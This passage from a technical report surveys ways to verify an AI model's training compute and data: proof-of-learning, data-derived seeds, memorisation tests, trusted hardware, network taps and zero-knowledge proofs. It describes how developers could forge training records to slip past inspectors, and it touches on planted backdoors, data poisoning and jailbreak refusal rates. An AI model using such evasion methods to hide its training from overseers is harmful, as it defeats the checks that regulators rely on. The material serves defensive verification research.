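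Deterrence gets much harder as the value of a breach rises. If the breach is worth $10 billion and the other figures stay the same, it pays unless the chance of detection is at least 96%. The trace view is therefore more convincing when applied to a company that wants to avoid paperwork than to a government that expects a decisive advantage over a rival.

The cost K is also hard to know. Researchers can measure the cost of the attacks they know about, but a cheaper one may exist. Shavit notes that later papers got around the original method for checking training transcripts, and Suliman and colleagues then found serious weaknesses in the known attacks. Once somebody writes a program that disguises a model cheaply, other developers can copy it instead of developing their own. However, a Verifier who keeps a copy of the weights can examine them years later with tests that didn't exist when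 the developer made up the false history.

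## The view that records made during training should carry the proof

The third view is that agreements should rely on records made during training. An inspector with an honest record can repeat some of the steps using the recorded data and settings and see whether the results match, without working backwards from the weights. A developer could write a convincing record afterwards, so most designs for these records control when the developer has to commit to each part.

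### Committing before the run

A commitment is a cryptographic hash that someone submits at a known time. Suppose a developer hashes its training data and settings on 1 March and sends the Verifier the resulting string, which doesn't reveal the data. If the developer hands over the data and settings a year later, the Verifier can hash them again and check that the strings match.

A Merkle tree lets the developer reveal one document without revealing the rest. The developer hashes every document, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, called the root, is left. It submits only the root. To show later that a document was in the set, it reveals the document and one neighbouring hash from each level, which is about 30 hashes for a billion documents.

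To forge a training step, a developer needs to know the weights before and after it. On 1 March those weights don't exist yet, so the developer can't choose false data to match them. If the developer commits to false data and then trains on the real data, the resulting weights won't match the false data, and it will be too late to choose better false data.

This argument fails if the weights already exist on 1 March. A developer could secretly train the model in January, spend February making a false record that leads to it, and then commit to that record and pretend to begin training. Shavit suggests having the chips log the commitment, to show that it came before any copy of the weights that the same chips log later. Another solution is to make the starting weights and the order of the data depend on the data, which makes a false record hard to construct even for somebody who has the finished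 model.

### Repeating part of the run

Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning in 2021 to settle disputes over who owns a model. The true owner should have a training transcript, and a thief who copied only the final weights should not. As Shavit describes the procedure, the Verifier:

1. checks that the first checkpoint looks random;
2. picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, k steps apart;
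3. starts from the earlier checkpoint in each pair and repeats the k steps with the recorded data;
4. measures the distance between the result and the later checkpoint, and rejects the transcript if it exceeds a tolerance ε.

A later version divides this distance by the average distance the weights moved during the segment in the original run and the repeat. If the weights moved about 10 units in each run and finished 0.1 apart, the error is about 1%.

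In the earlier example of 250,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, repeating 20 of the 250 segments takes 8% of the original computation. If the developer faked 25 segments, the Verifier has almost a 90% chance of picking at least one of them. But if only one segment is false, the chance is 8%, and a developer may need to fake only one. They can join the start of one genuine run to the end of another, so that every segment except the join repeats perfectly.

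Ordinary rounding noise makes the tolerance hard to set, as the forgery experiments showed, and it accumulates over a long segment. Closer checkpoints reduce this accumulation but take more storage. Developers can also remove most of the noise by making the chips do everything in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang found in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that this slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight Nvidia H100 chips by 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. They didn't measure a full-scale run, and some ways of dividing a large model between chips are harder to make repeatable. The repeatable settings they tried cut communication bandwidth by 64% to 89% for large messages between chips in the same server.

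Even then, chips occasionally produce a wrong number without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run of 10 million chip-hours would contain 100 to 1,000 such errors. A Verifier who treats every mismatch as cheating would accuse honest developers, and a cheat could try to pass off deliberate changes as hardware faults.

Storage is a smaller problem at this level of detail. Resuming training properly from a checkpoint requires the weights and the two running averages that the Adam method keeps for each weight. For the 8-billion-parameter example, that comes to about 80 gigabytes if the weights take 16 bits and the averages 32 bits each. All 250 checkpoints would take 20 terabytes. Developers save checkpoints anyway, so the main extra requirement is keeping them until the Verifier has finished.

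Proof-of-learning was designed to stop a thief, but an arms-control inspector has to worry about the developer, who knows the true transcript. Shavit calls this harder task proof-of-training-transcript. A solution has to accept honest transcripts with high probability. It also has to be F-hard, meaning that producing a false transcript that passes takes at least time F, and J-efficient, meaning that the Verifier's checks take at most time J. A good protocol would have a small J and a very large F.

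Under the definition, a transcript is false only if its data or settings differ from the true ones by more than a chosen amount. A protocol could therefore meet the definition and still miss one hidden document. Shavit doesn't offer a protocol with a proven F and leaves finding one to later work.

### A seed made from the data

Other researchers soon found ways to get false transcripts past the early proof-of-learning checks. Some chose a supposedly random starting point that was close to the finished weights, and others created data that pushed the weights in the direction they wanted. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) responded in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* with methods for what they call proof-of-training-data, which aim to establish which data produced a model but not to verify every setting.

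They divide the problem in two. A transcript is unique if the developer can't find a second dataset that would honestly lead to the same weights under the rules. It is faithful if its checkpoints really came from training on the data it lists. Repeating segments tests faithfulness. For uniqueness, they remove the developer's freedom to choose the random seed, the number from which a computer generates all its "random" choices. The seed is

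s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

where H is a public hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items in the dataset, ∘ means joining strings end to end, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer picks. An agreed program turns s into the starting weights and the order of the data. The Verifier can recalculate both from the data, or even from the hashes of the data.

A forger might want to add a document that will change the weights in a particular way at step 5,000. Adding it to the dataset changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the position of every document. The new document then lands at an unpredictable point in a new run, and nobody has calculated the weights at that point. The forger can try different values of r, but each dataset allows only about 4.3 billion of them, and testing each one takes a full training run.

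The rule also closes a simpler loophole, in which a developer reports one long run as several short ones, each "starting" where the last one ended. The rule requires every run to start from weights that the public program generated.

This defence would achieve nothing for the straight line fitted to scattered points, because every starting point leads to the same line. Choi and colleagues argue informally that large networks are different because of permutation symmetry. If the many reordered versions of a finished model are far enough apart, a random start has almost no chance of arriving near one particular file. They acknowledge that the argument depends on this distance, which they haven't proved is large enough for networks in general. They also can't rule out data that would push the weights the same way from almost any starting point, though they knew of no method for making it.

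### Using a model's memory of recent data

A developer might commit to a dataset properly and then invent the checkpoints. Repeating every training segment would expose this but take as much compute as the original run, so Choi and colleagues looked for a test that a Verifier could apply to all the segments with little compute. They found that a language model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen, and that this advantage fades as training continues.

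They measure the advantage for a piece of text d, at a checkpoint with weights W, as

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out text) − (loss on d)

The loss is the model's prediction error, and the held-out text comes from the end of the shuffled dataset, so the developer can't choose it. If the average loss on the held-out text is 3.20 and the loss on d is 3.15, M is 0.05. Some text is easy to predict even for a model that hasn't trained on it, so the change in M from one checkpoint to the next is more useful than M itself. In an honest transcript, M should jump at the checkpoint right after training on d.

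The jump also helps to show whether the developer skipped some of the declared data. The test uses a threshold that 10% of held-out texts fall below. Text that the model trained on should seldom fall below it, but about 10% of any skipped text will. If 5% of a segment's text falls below the threshold, the developer skipped at most about half of the segment.

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined published checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, whose developers had released the exact order of the training data. The memory effect appeared in all four. It was clearer in the larger models and weaker towards the end of training, and in the smallest Pythia model the final checkpoints barely showed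 it. They then simulated four attacks on GPT-2:

| Attack | What they simulated | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Switching to a different run after the ninth checkpoint | The weights jumped unusually far at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memory of data from before it |
| Interpolation | Inventing checkpoints on a straight line between the fifth checkpoint and the final weights | The held-out loss looked normal, but the memory test failed using 1% of the data |
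| Data addition | Adding 50% more of the same kind of text, or 5% of computer code, to one segment | The memory test found nothing, but the weights moved suspiciously far and repeating the segment exposed the addition |
| Data subtraction | Skipping 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment | The memory test distinguished even the smallest omission from honest training, using 1% of the data |

The subtraction test gave poor results on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model but worked on the two larger ones.

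The new tests add about 1.3% to the computation of the original run. For each segment, the Verifier calculates the loss on four samples, each 1% of the segment's size. Calculating a loss takes about a third of the computation of training on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% × 1/3. If the Verifier also repeats 20 of the 250 segments, the total rises to over 9%.

Data addition is the most relevant attack for a compute limit, since a developer who wants to understate a run's computation has to hide some of the training. It's also the attack that the low-compute test misses, because the Verifier can't test for memorization of text they don't know about. But hiding a lot of computation would require adding data to many segments, and repeating a few randomly chosen segments would probably expose that. Adding 50% more data to 10 of the 250 segments would be harder to catch, but it would raise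 the run's total computation by only 2%.

The gap is much more serious for rules about data. A few hundred documents can matter a great deal if they teach the model something forbidden, and Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. They also suggest that a cheat might combine attacks, or secretly use a lower learning rate (which makes each correction smaller) to disguise a suspicious jump. All of this evidence comes from models of at most a billion parameters, far smaller than those treaties would regulate.

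### Checking a record without handing it over

A training transcript contains most of what a company or government would like to keep secret, including the data, the code and the weights. Choi and colleagues assume that the Verifier can see all of it and will keep it confidential. That arrangement might work between a regulator and a domestic company but not between rival states.

Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides have checked and that has no connection to the outside world. The Prover first gives the Verifier only hashes of the transcript. Later, the Prover loads the real files into the cluster, which confirms that they match the hashes, runs the agreed tests and reports whether they passed. The cluster needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the original run, which may be difficult if the developer uses unusual chips. Choi and colleagues suggest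 that the developer could instead repeat a chosen segment on its own machines and save checkpoints closer together. The Verifier would then pick one of the shorter segments, and they would repeat the process until the remaining segment was short enough to be practical to check.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model whose weights they aren't allowed to see. It uses hardware that is already on sale. The check runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that lets an outsider verify which program it is running. Such areas are too small to hold a large model, so AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network for a few training steps. During training, the cloud company stores the numbers that pass between blocks and sends their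 hashes to the customer. Afterwards, the customer picks some blocks, and the protected area recalculates them and compares the results.

Jin and colleagues tested AFTUNE on real hardware. Training took 18% to 36% longer for Llama-3.1-8B and 11% to 28% longer for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-14B, and larger blocks cost less. In a middle setting for the Llama model, with blocks of four layers by eight steps, the overhead was 21% and each block took 48 seconds to check. They calculated the chance of detecting various kinds of cheating at that setting:

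- If the company skips a quarter of the steps, checking 5% of the blocks catches it 87% of the time.
- If it poisons 10% of the training samples, checking 20% of all blocks catches it only 36% of the time. Checking 10% of the blocks that receive the input data raises that to 98%.
- If it alters 10% of the weights at a single step, the customer has to check half of all blocks for a 50% chance.

Rounding noise was less of an obstacle here than in the forgery experiments. Jin and colleagues tried to plant backdoors and other faults by making small changes to the weights. The changes that worked were orders of magnitude larger than the error from recalculating a training block, even in bfloat16. This result applies to attempts to make a model misbehave, but a developer who wants to hide where the model's training data came from may be able to do so with smaller errors.

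AFTUNE is the most complete working system discussed here, but it solves an easier problem than an arms-control inspector has. The customer supplies the training data and already trusts a published hash of the base model, so nobody has to establish how the base model was made. Its records are also much bulkier than ordinary checkpoints. The middle setting stored 146 gigabytes for 2,048 training samples. At the same rate, a trillion tokens in samples of 2,000 tokens each would need about 36,000 terabytes. That rate may be acceptable for a short fine-tuning job, but pretraining would require recording far less often or discarding most of the records early.

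### Records that hardware makes

In the designs so far, the developer writes the record, and the Verifier tests whether it is consistent. A developer could in principle produce a consistent record of a run that never happened while its chips did something else. Some proposals therefore add evidence from equipment that the developer doesn't control.

Shavit proposes that the firmware (built-in control software) on each AI chip should occasionally freeze the chip and hash the weights in its memory. It would do this at random moments, because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in false weights just beforehand. The chip would keep the hash or send it to a server that the Verifier trusts, and the developer would later have to provide a transcript that explains the hashed weights. If a chip hashed its weights once every ten days on average, it would have a 95% chance of doing so at least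 once during a 30-day run.

An owner with unlimited access to a chip could tamper with it, so inspectors would need to examine a random sample of chips in person. For an owner of 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates that about 3,000 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run the size of PaLM, a Google model that took 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, about an eighth as large, with the same probability would take about 24,000. The scheme is still a proposal that would require changes to chips, and firmware can't yet reliably tell AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling.

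Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose monitoring the network cables instead. In a large training run, the servers must exchange results at every step. A network tap, a passive device that the auditor owns and installs, would copy and hash this traffic. Since the traffic pattern repeats with each step, the auditor could count the steps and compare the total with the number the developer declared. The researchers estimate that new verification chips would take six to ten years to reach regulators, while a working demonstration of their own system could be ready in about three years.

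However, a tap can't capture traffic between chips inside the same server. Nobody has yet built an open, formally verified tap that is fast enough, or settled how to match the bytes on the cable to the quantities in the training calculation.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of pretraining

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince somebody that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. This would remove the need for a trusted cluster, but the existing methods are extremely slow. One system takes up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and an earlier estimate was that proving training would multiply the computation required by about 500,000. The existing systems also replace the chips' rounded arithmetic with exact arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one that took place.

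In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way around both problems. The developer commits to the model's design, its data and its starting weights. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step. Once these hashes are fixed, the auditor picks a step, a set of results from that step and random entries in that set. The developer recalculates that part of the run and proves that the chosen entries match both the hashes and the declared calculation, including the rounding.

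The auditor saves work by checking only a sample. If 1% of the entries in a set are wrong, the probability that 4,605 random checks miss all of them is about 10^-20. That probability rises to about 1% if 0.1% of the entries are wrong, and to about 63% if 0.01% are wrong. These figures assume that the auditor picked the right step and the right set.

The proofs could carry a running total of the computation, with each step adding its FLOP and showing that the total is still below a declared maximum. This would give a regulator an upper limit on final-run compute, which finished weights can't provide. A developer who secretly used more data than it declared would also be fairly easy to catch. If it trained on α times the declared amount, Q random checks of the input data would detect this with probability

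1 − α^(−Q)

If a developer trained on twice the data it declared, seven checks would detect the excess with a probability above 99%. The limit would apply only to recorded runs, so it would not show whether the developer had declared all its runs.

A training run the size of Llama 3.1-405B's would cost the developer an estimated 2% to 10% more, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million budget. Most of that comes from making the calculation repeatable, a cost Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured on the much smaller 7-billion-parameter model. They largely estimated the rest. Proving one complete training step would take 1,024 chips about seven hours. Their plan is to keep the weights from the most recent 100 steps, which take up 81 terabytes, and reconstruct earlier steps when necessary.

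The word "possible" in their title is optimistic. They list 13 unsolved problems. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the full backward calculation, which works out the corrections to the weights, for a language model of even a million parameters in the arithmetic that chips actually use. They say a fundamental obstacle to such a proof would force them to redesign the protocol. The design also doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts or runs spread over several data centres, both common in frontier training.

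### When the data doesn't exist yet

Reinforcement learning is a problem for all of these designs, because the model generates much of its own training data. A developer can't commit on 1 March to answers that the model will write in April. When the model does write them, the developer already has the weights that produced them and may be able to choose among possible answers to steer the next update. Choi and colleagues say their defence against second datasets doesn't apply here.

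They have a partial solution for data that arrives in instalments. The developer commits to each instalment before training on it and derives a new seed from its contents. This works if each instalment is large enough that the developer can't keep trying orderings until it finds one it likes. In reinforcement learning, the contents depend on the current weights, so a seed derived from those contents comes too late to stop the developer from selecting the data.

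Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest committing to the process that generates the data. The developer would fix the current weights, the random seed and the rules for choosing each token, which together determine every answer the model writes if the hardware gives repeatable results. A Verifier could then regenerate a sample of answers and compare them with the record. They recommend starting with tasks that a fixed program can mark, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. If another AI model marks the answers, its training needs to be recorded too.

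This is only a plan so far. It would be harder to apply to a model that learns by browsing the web or talking to people, because a Verifier can't regenerate the web pages or the people's replies. The developer would have to log those inputs as they arrived, and the Verifier would need independent evidence that the log was genuine.

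## How alike independently trained networks are

If separate training runs ended in interchangeable models, no one could tell from a finished model which run produced it. Researchers can test this by training the same network several times, changing only the random seed, and comparing the results. How similar the networks appear depends a good deal on which properties they compare.

### Scores, answers and representations

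The simplest comparison is accuracy, but two models with the same accuracy can get different questions right. If each gets 60 out of 100 right, they might have all 60 correct answers in common, or only 20.

To compare individual answers, you need to allow for matches that happen by chance. Cohen's kappa does this:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of questions on which the two models give the same answer, and c is the share expected if they chose independently. If two models answer 200 four-option questions and each uses the four options equally often, c is 0.25. If they match on 125 of the questions, p is 0.625 and κ is (0.625 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.5. A κ of 1 means the answers always match, and 0 means they match no more often than chance.

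Some of that agreement comes from both models being right. Two models that each answer 60% of these questions correctly, and make their mistakes independently, would give the same answer on about 41% of them, for a κ of 0.22.

Kappa also misses differences that don't change the chosen answer. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares all the probabilities that two models assign to the next token:

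KL(A‖B) = Σ a log₂(a/b)

where a and b are the probabilities that models A and B give to the same token, and the sum covers every possible token. Suppose the text so far is "She poured a cup of". Model A gives tea 1/2, coffee 1/4, water 1/8 and milk 1/8, while model B swaps the figures for coffee and water. Both models would choose tea, so kappa counts a match. The KL divergence is 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × (−1), or 1/8 of a bit. It would be zero if the probabilities were identical.

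Researchers can also compare the models' representations, the intermediate values each network calculates for a given input. Because the order of the units is arbitrary, they usually compare relationships between inputs, such as whether two sentences with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other.

### Same score, different answers

*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every run used the same code, settings and 300 billion tokens of English text. The seed changed the starting weights and how the program grouped documents into batches.

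For each model size, accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but individual answers varied much more. On two sets of science questions, κ between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, settled near 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. In the example above, a κ of 0.5 meant different answers to 75 of the 200 questions. The early peak probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge, since the models had barely begun to do better than guessing. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models were all choosing the same wrong default answer.

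Two of the 50 runs were outliers, with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were 410-million-parameter models whose prediction error spiked during training. Statistics of their weights, such as overall size and spread, diverged from those of the other runs long before accuracy fell. This gives the trace view some support, but the analysis used a series of checkpoints, and an inspector may have only the last one. Other researchers also later found that some of the published runs were mislabeled.

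Differences between seeds can be larger for behaviour that developers don't usually measure. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared copies of BERT, an older language model, that differed only in their pretraining seed. A measure of gender bias averaged 0.45, with a spread of 0.11 between seeds. Regrouping the results at random, regardless of seed, gave a spread of only 0.05, so the seeds seem to have made a difference. Van der Wal and colleagues also saw large variation on bias tests, but attributed it to unreliable tests.

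### Growing apart while improving

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, applied KL divergence to five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each size. They found four phases:

| Steps | Similarity between seeds | What the models were learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Barely changed | Almost nothing; every token got about the same probability |
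| 16 to 256 | Rose sharply | How common each token is, regardless of context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Fell sharply | To use context, though differently in each run |
| From 2,000 | Rose slowly | To make better use of earlier text |

Prediction error fell throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the models became less alike even as their predictions improved. After that, the larger models became more alike again faster than the smaller ones. The smallest barely did, and finished about as different from each other as they had started.

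Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn stable predictions. Models that matched the true next-token probabilities exactly would all agree, but small models can't do this, and their predictions can be wrong in many different ways. They also point out that the last phase begins when induction heads appear, which are parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. Induction heads may help to stabilise training, but the only evidence so far is that the timing coincides.

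Models from different seeds ended up close on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but further apart on rare tokens than they had been before training. This suggests that an inspector looking for traces of a particular run should test the model on rare tokens.

These results come from 4,662 tokens of English text. The five seeds include one of the two 410-million-parameter outliers, and including that outlier may make the largest models look less alike than they normally would. But the later phases also appeared in the MultiBERTs, which have a different design.

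### The run matters more than the recipe

If two models from the same recipe give different answers, an outsider might be able to use those answers to tell which run a model came from. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) started with 75 published models of 1 billion parameters each, trained on 25 data recipes (choices of sources and filters) with three pretraining seeds per recipe. The researchers gave every model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They then measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 test prompts, and calculated how closely these rates correlated between models, correcting for random variation in the responses.

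For the most closely studied data recipe, two models from the same pretraining run had a correlation of 0.985, while two models from different runs had a correlation of 0.814. Across all 25 recipes, the averages were 0.984 and 0.811. When the models also differed in recipe, the correlation fell to 0.779. Changing the run therefore lowered the correlation about five times as much as also changing the recipe.

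Chang and colleagues retrained one model twice from its original seed, which fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data, but the reruns did not reproduce the original's behaviour. The original and the two reruns had an average correlation of 0.844, which closes less than a fifth of the gap between 0.814 and 0.985. Even the two reruns, which used the same hardware and software, had a correlation of only 0.851 with each other. In a further test, sharing only the starting weights or only the data order made no detectable difference.

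This is probably because tiny rounding differences grow during training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all randomness from training, copied a network partway through a run, altered one copy slightly and trained both on identical data. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to make the copies reach different solutions, but the effect faded rapidly as training went on. A Verifier therefore can't check a claimed history by repeating the whole run on ordinary chips and expecting the same model. Proof-of-learning largely avoids this problem by repeating only short segments of the run.

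Chang and colleagues also tested whether the refusal rates could identify a run. They kept one model from each of the 75 runs as a reference and compared the other model from each run with all 75 references. The closest match came from the right run every time, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 randomly selected prompts. Identifying the data recipe of an unfamiliar run was much harder, and they got 24 out of 50 right.

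So models with similar benchmark scores can still behave differently enough to show which run they came from. This is less useful for checking a compute limit, because the method needs a reference model from every candidate run and doesn't estimate how long each run lasted. The two models from each run had also been through nearly identical later training, so the matching might work less well after a different kind of fine-tuning.

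### Comparing attention

The same ordering appears inside the models. A transformer relates tokens to one another through many units called attention heads. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) measures how much attention each token in a document receives from all the heads together. It compares 67 models on 850 documents and, separately, Pythia models that differ only in their seed. The table lists its correlations next to those for refusal rates.

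| What the two models share | Refusal rates (Chang and colleagues) | Attention to each token (Maiorca and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with different later training | 0.985 | 0.968 |
| The same recipe and seed, trained again | 0.844 | – |
| The same recipe with another seed | 0.814 | 0.821 |
| The same architecture, with different data or from another laboratory | 0.779 | 0.788 |
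| Neither laboratory nor data | – | 0.755 |

The two columns use different kinds of correlation, so it is a coincidence that the numbers are so close. The 0.821 also needs some caution because Maiorca and colleagues measured the seed pairs on longer stretches of text and included very small models in the average. Two 410-million-parameter runs with different seeds had a correlation of 0.900. The difference between the last two rows is smaller than the variation within either group.

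All these attention figures are high because the text largely determines which tokens matter. When Maiorca and colleagues compared two models' attention on different documents, the correlation fell to 0.014. They also proved that, under certain smoothness assumptions, models that make nearly the same next-token predictions must respond similarly to their inputs. A high score is therefore weak evidence of shared ancestry unless the inspector knows how alike unrelated models are.

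How a model divides its attention among its heads is more distinctive. The correlation on this measure was 0.990 between a base model and a version trained from it, and 0.373 between models with different architectures. But it reached 0.820 between models from different families with the same architecture. No two of the 67 models differed only in their seed, so it is unclear whether this measure could distinguish two runs of the same recipe.

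### Are they the same network in disguise?

Older research suggested that independently trained networks might be much more alike than their weights make them appear. Researchers test this by mixing two networks' weights in various proportions and checking whether the mixture predicts worse than the originals. If two models each have a loss of 3 and the half-and-half mixture has a loss of 5, the loss barrier between them is 2. Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier is close to zero at every proportion.

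*Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026) traces the idea to Entezari and colleagues, who conjectured in 2022 that the barrier would mostly disappear if you first reordered one network's units to line up with the other's. Ainsworth and colleagues found support for this a year later in several kinds of network. Reordering often wasn't enough for transformers, but *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) reports paths with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 models, found by also using rotations and other changes that preserve a model's outputs.

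Results for larger models are mixed. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports a low barrier for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but a much higher one for OLMo-7B, a model of similar size.

A low barrier between networks from different training runs doesn't show that they are essentially the same model, because networks that do different things can also be merged. Ito and colleagues merged a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing, after reordering the units so that the two calculations interfered with each other as little as possible. The merged network's predictions were close to those you would get by combining the outputs of the two originals.

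Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. It states that the representations of increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical picture of the world, even if the models have different designs or learn from different kinds of data. Gröger and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they found that larger models get inflated similarity scores. After they corrected for this, most of the trend in overall similarity disappeared, but larger models still increasingly agreed on which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours.

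Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the trend, so models may still be converging overall. Models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds can look very similar on some measures. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), the pattern of which layers resemble which correlated above 0.99 between seeds, but this shows only that the models have a similar internal layout.

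*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) shows that raw similarity scores can be misleading. On centred kernel alignment, a common measure of similarity, models with random weights scored 0.864, while trained models scored 0.612. The untrained models had learned nothing, so much of the similarity must come from the design of the networks.

### Capable models make similar mistakes

The strongest evidence that models are becoming more alike comes from their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average in one collection of test results and 42% in another. Both rates were about double what chance would predict, or higher. More accurate models agreed more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that similarity rose with ability,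 using a version of kappa that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

Models from rival laboratories show the same tendency. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because surprising events cause everyone to make errors, but this affects people too, so it alone doesn't explain why the models' correlations are higher.

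Unrelated models make many of the same mistakes, which makes it harder for an inspector to recognise a model's history from them. But closely related models can agree much more often than average. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a Llama model that handles images and a related text-only model gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, compared with an average of 60% for that collection. Even if all models become more alike, close relatives may still stand out for some time.

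### An experiment at frontier scale

It isn't clear whether these differences between runs persist in the largest models. In Chang and colleagues' tests, the gap between models that shared a run and models that shared only a recipe was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. These results, the faster reconvergence of larger models and the growing similarity of errors give some reason to expect the gap to shrink, but three sizes are far too few to show whether it would close.

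Repeated runs at larger sizes are rare because they are expensive. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights, using 210 billion tokens each. Each run took about 8.8 × 10^21 FLOP by the 6ND rule, less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold, and about 15,000 hours of chip time according to Chang and colleagues. The checkpoints would be an obvious place to repeat their test, but they were still not public when van der Wal and colleagues wrote in 2025.

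A decisive experiment would have to vary training compute as well as the seed, since a treaty inspector cares about how much compute a developer used and seldom about the seed. A laboratory could train three models at 10^25 FLOP from one recipe with different seeds, then three more that reach the same benchmark scores with much less compute in the final run, for instance by learning from a stronger model's outputs. Each model would go through several kinds of later training. Outside testers would get the final weights of all six models and the training histories of two from each group, and would have to work out how the laboratory had trained the remaining two.

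The test needs repeated runs of each kind of model, because with only one of each, any difference the testers found might be the ordinary difference between two runs. If they could recognise further-trained copies of a run they already knew but couldn't classify a new one, they could identify a run from its weights but not tell how much compute it took. If they could reliably classify new runs, the weights would contain a usable trace of the compute. Other laboratories would have to repeat the test with different recipes to establish that, because one laboratory's two recipes wouldn't be enough.

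The three larger runs alone would take 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which few developers would use for a test of this kind. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens instead would take about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP per full run, so six full runs would use about half the computation of one run at the EU threshold.

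## How distillation, pruning and upcycling place compute outside the final run

A developer with a strong model can use it to make another with a fairly small training run, and the new model may be much better than a run of that size would normally produce.

### A student and its teacher

Suppose a developer again trains a student with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. This time a teacher with 70 billion parameters processes the same text and calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the student learns to match those probabilities. The teacher's weights don't change, so it needs only a forward pass (the calculation from input to output) for each token. These passes take 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, the same as in the earlier example, where the teacher generated the text.

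The teacher's own training run used 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Cumulative compute is therefore about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 135 times the final run.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give a general formula for this cost. If each forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter, it becomes

C ≈ 6N_S D_S + a(2N_T D_S) + b(6N_T D_T)

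where S stands for the student and T for the teacher. The value of a is 1 if you count the teacher's forward passes and 0 if you don't, and b does the same for the teacher's training. For the example, the four combinations give:

| What the total includes | FLOP | Multiple of the final run |
|---|---|---|
| The student's run only | 4.8 × 10^22 | 1 |
| The student's run and the teacher's forward passes | 1.9 × 10^23 | 3.9 |
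| The student's run and the teacher's training | 6.3 × 10^24 | 132 |
| All three | 6.5 × 10^24 | 135 |

Leaving out the forward passes can make sense if the developer stored the teacher's probabilities and reuses them for many students, but it is harder to justify leaving out the teacher's training when the aim is to estimate what the student can do. If the developer trains 20 students and counts a twentieth of the teacher's training toward each, each student's total falls to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, although no student is any less capable. A developer could therefore lower one student's total by training 19 others it didn't want.

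Counting a larger teacher's compute can put the student over a regulatory threshold. If Llama 3.1-405B were the teacher, the student's own run would still use 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, but cumulative compute would be about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU's threshold.

### When distillation saves computation

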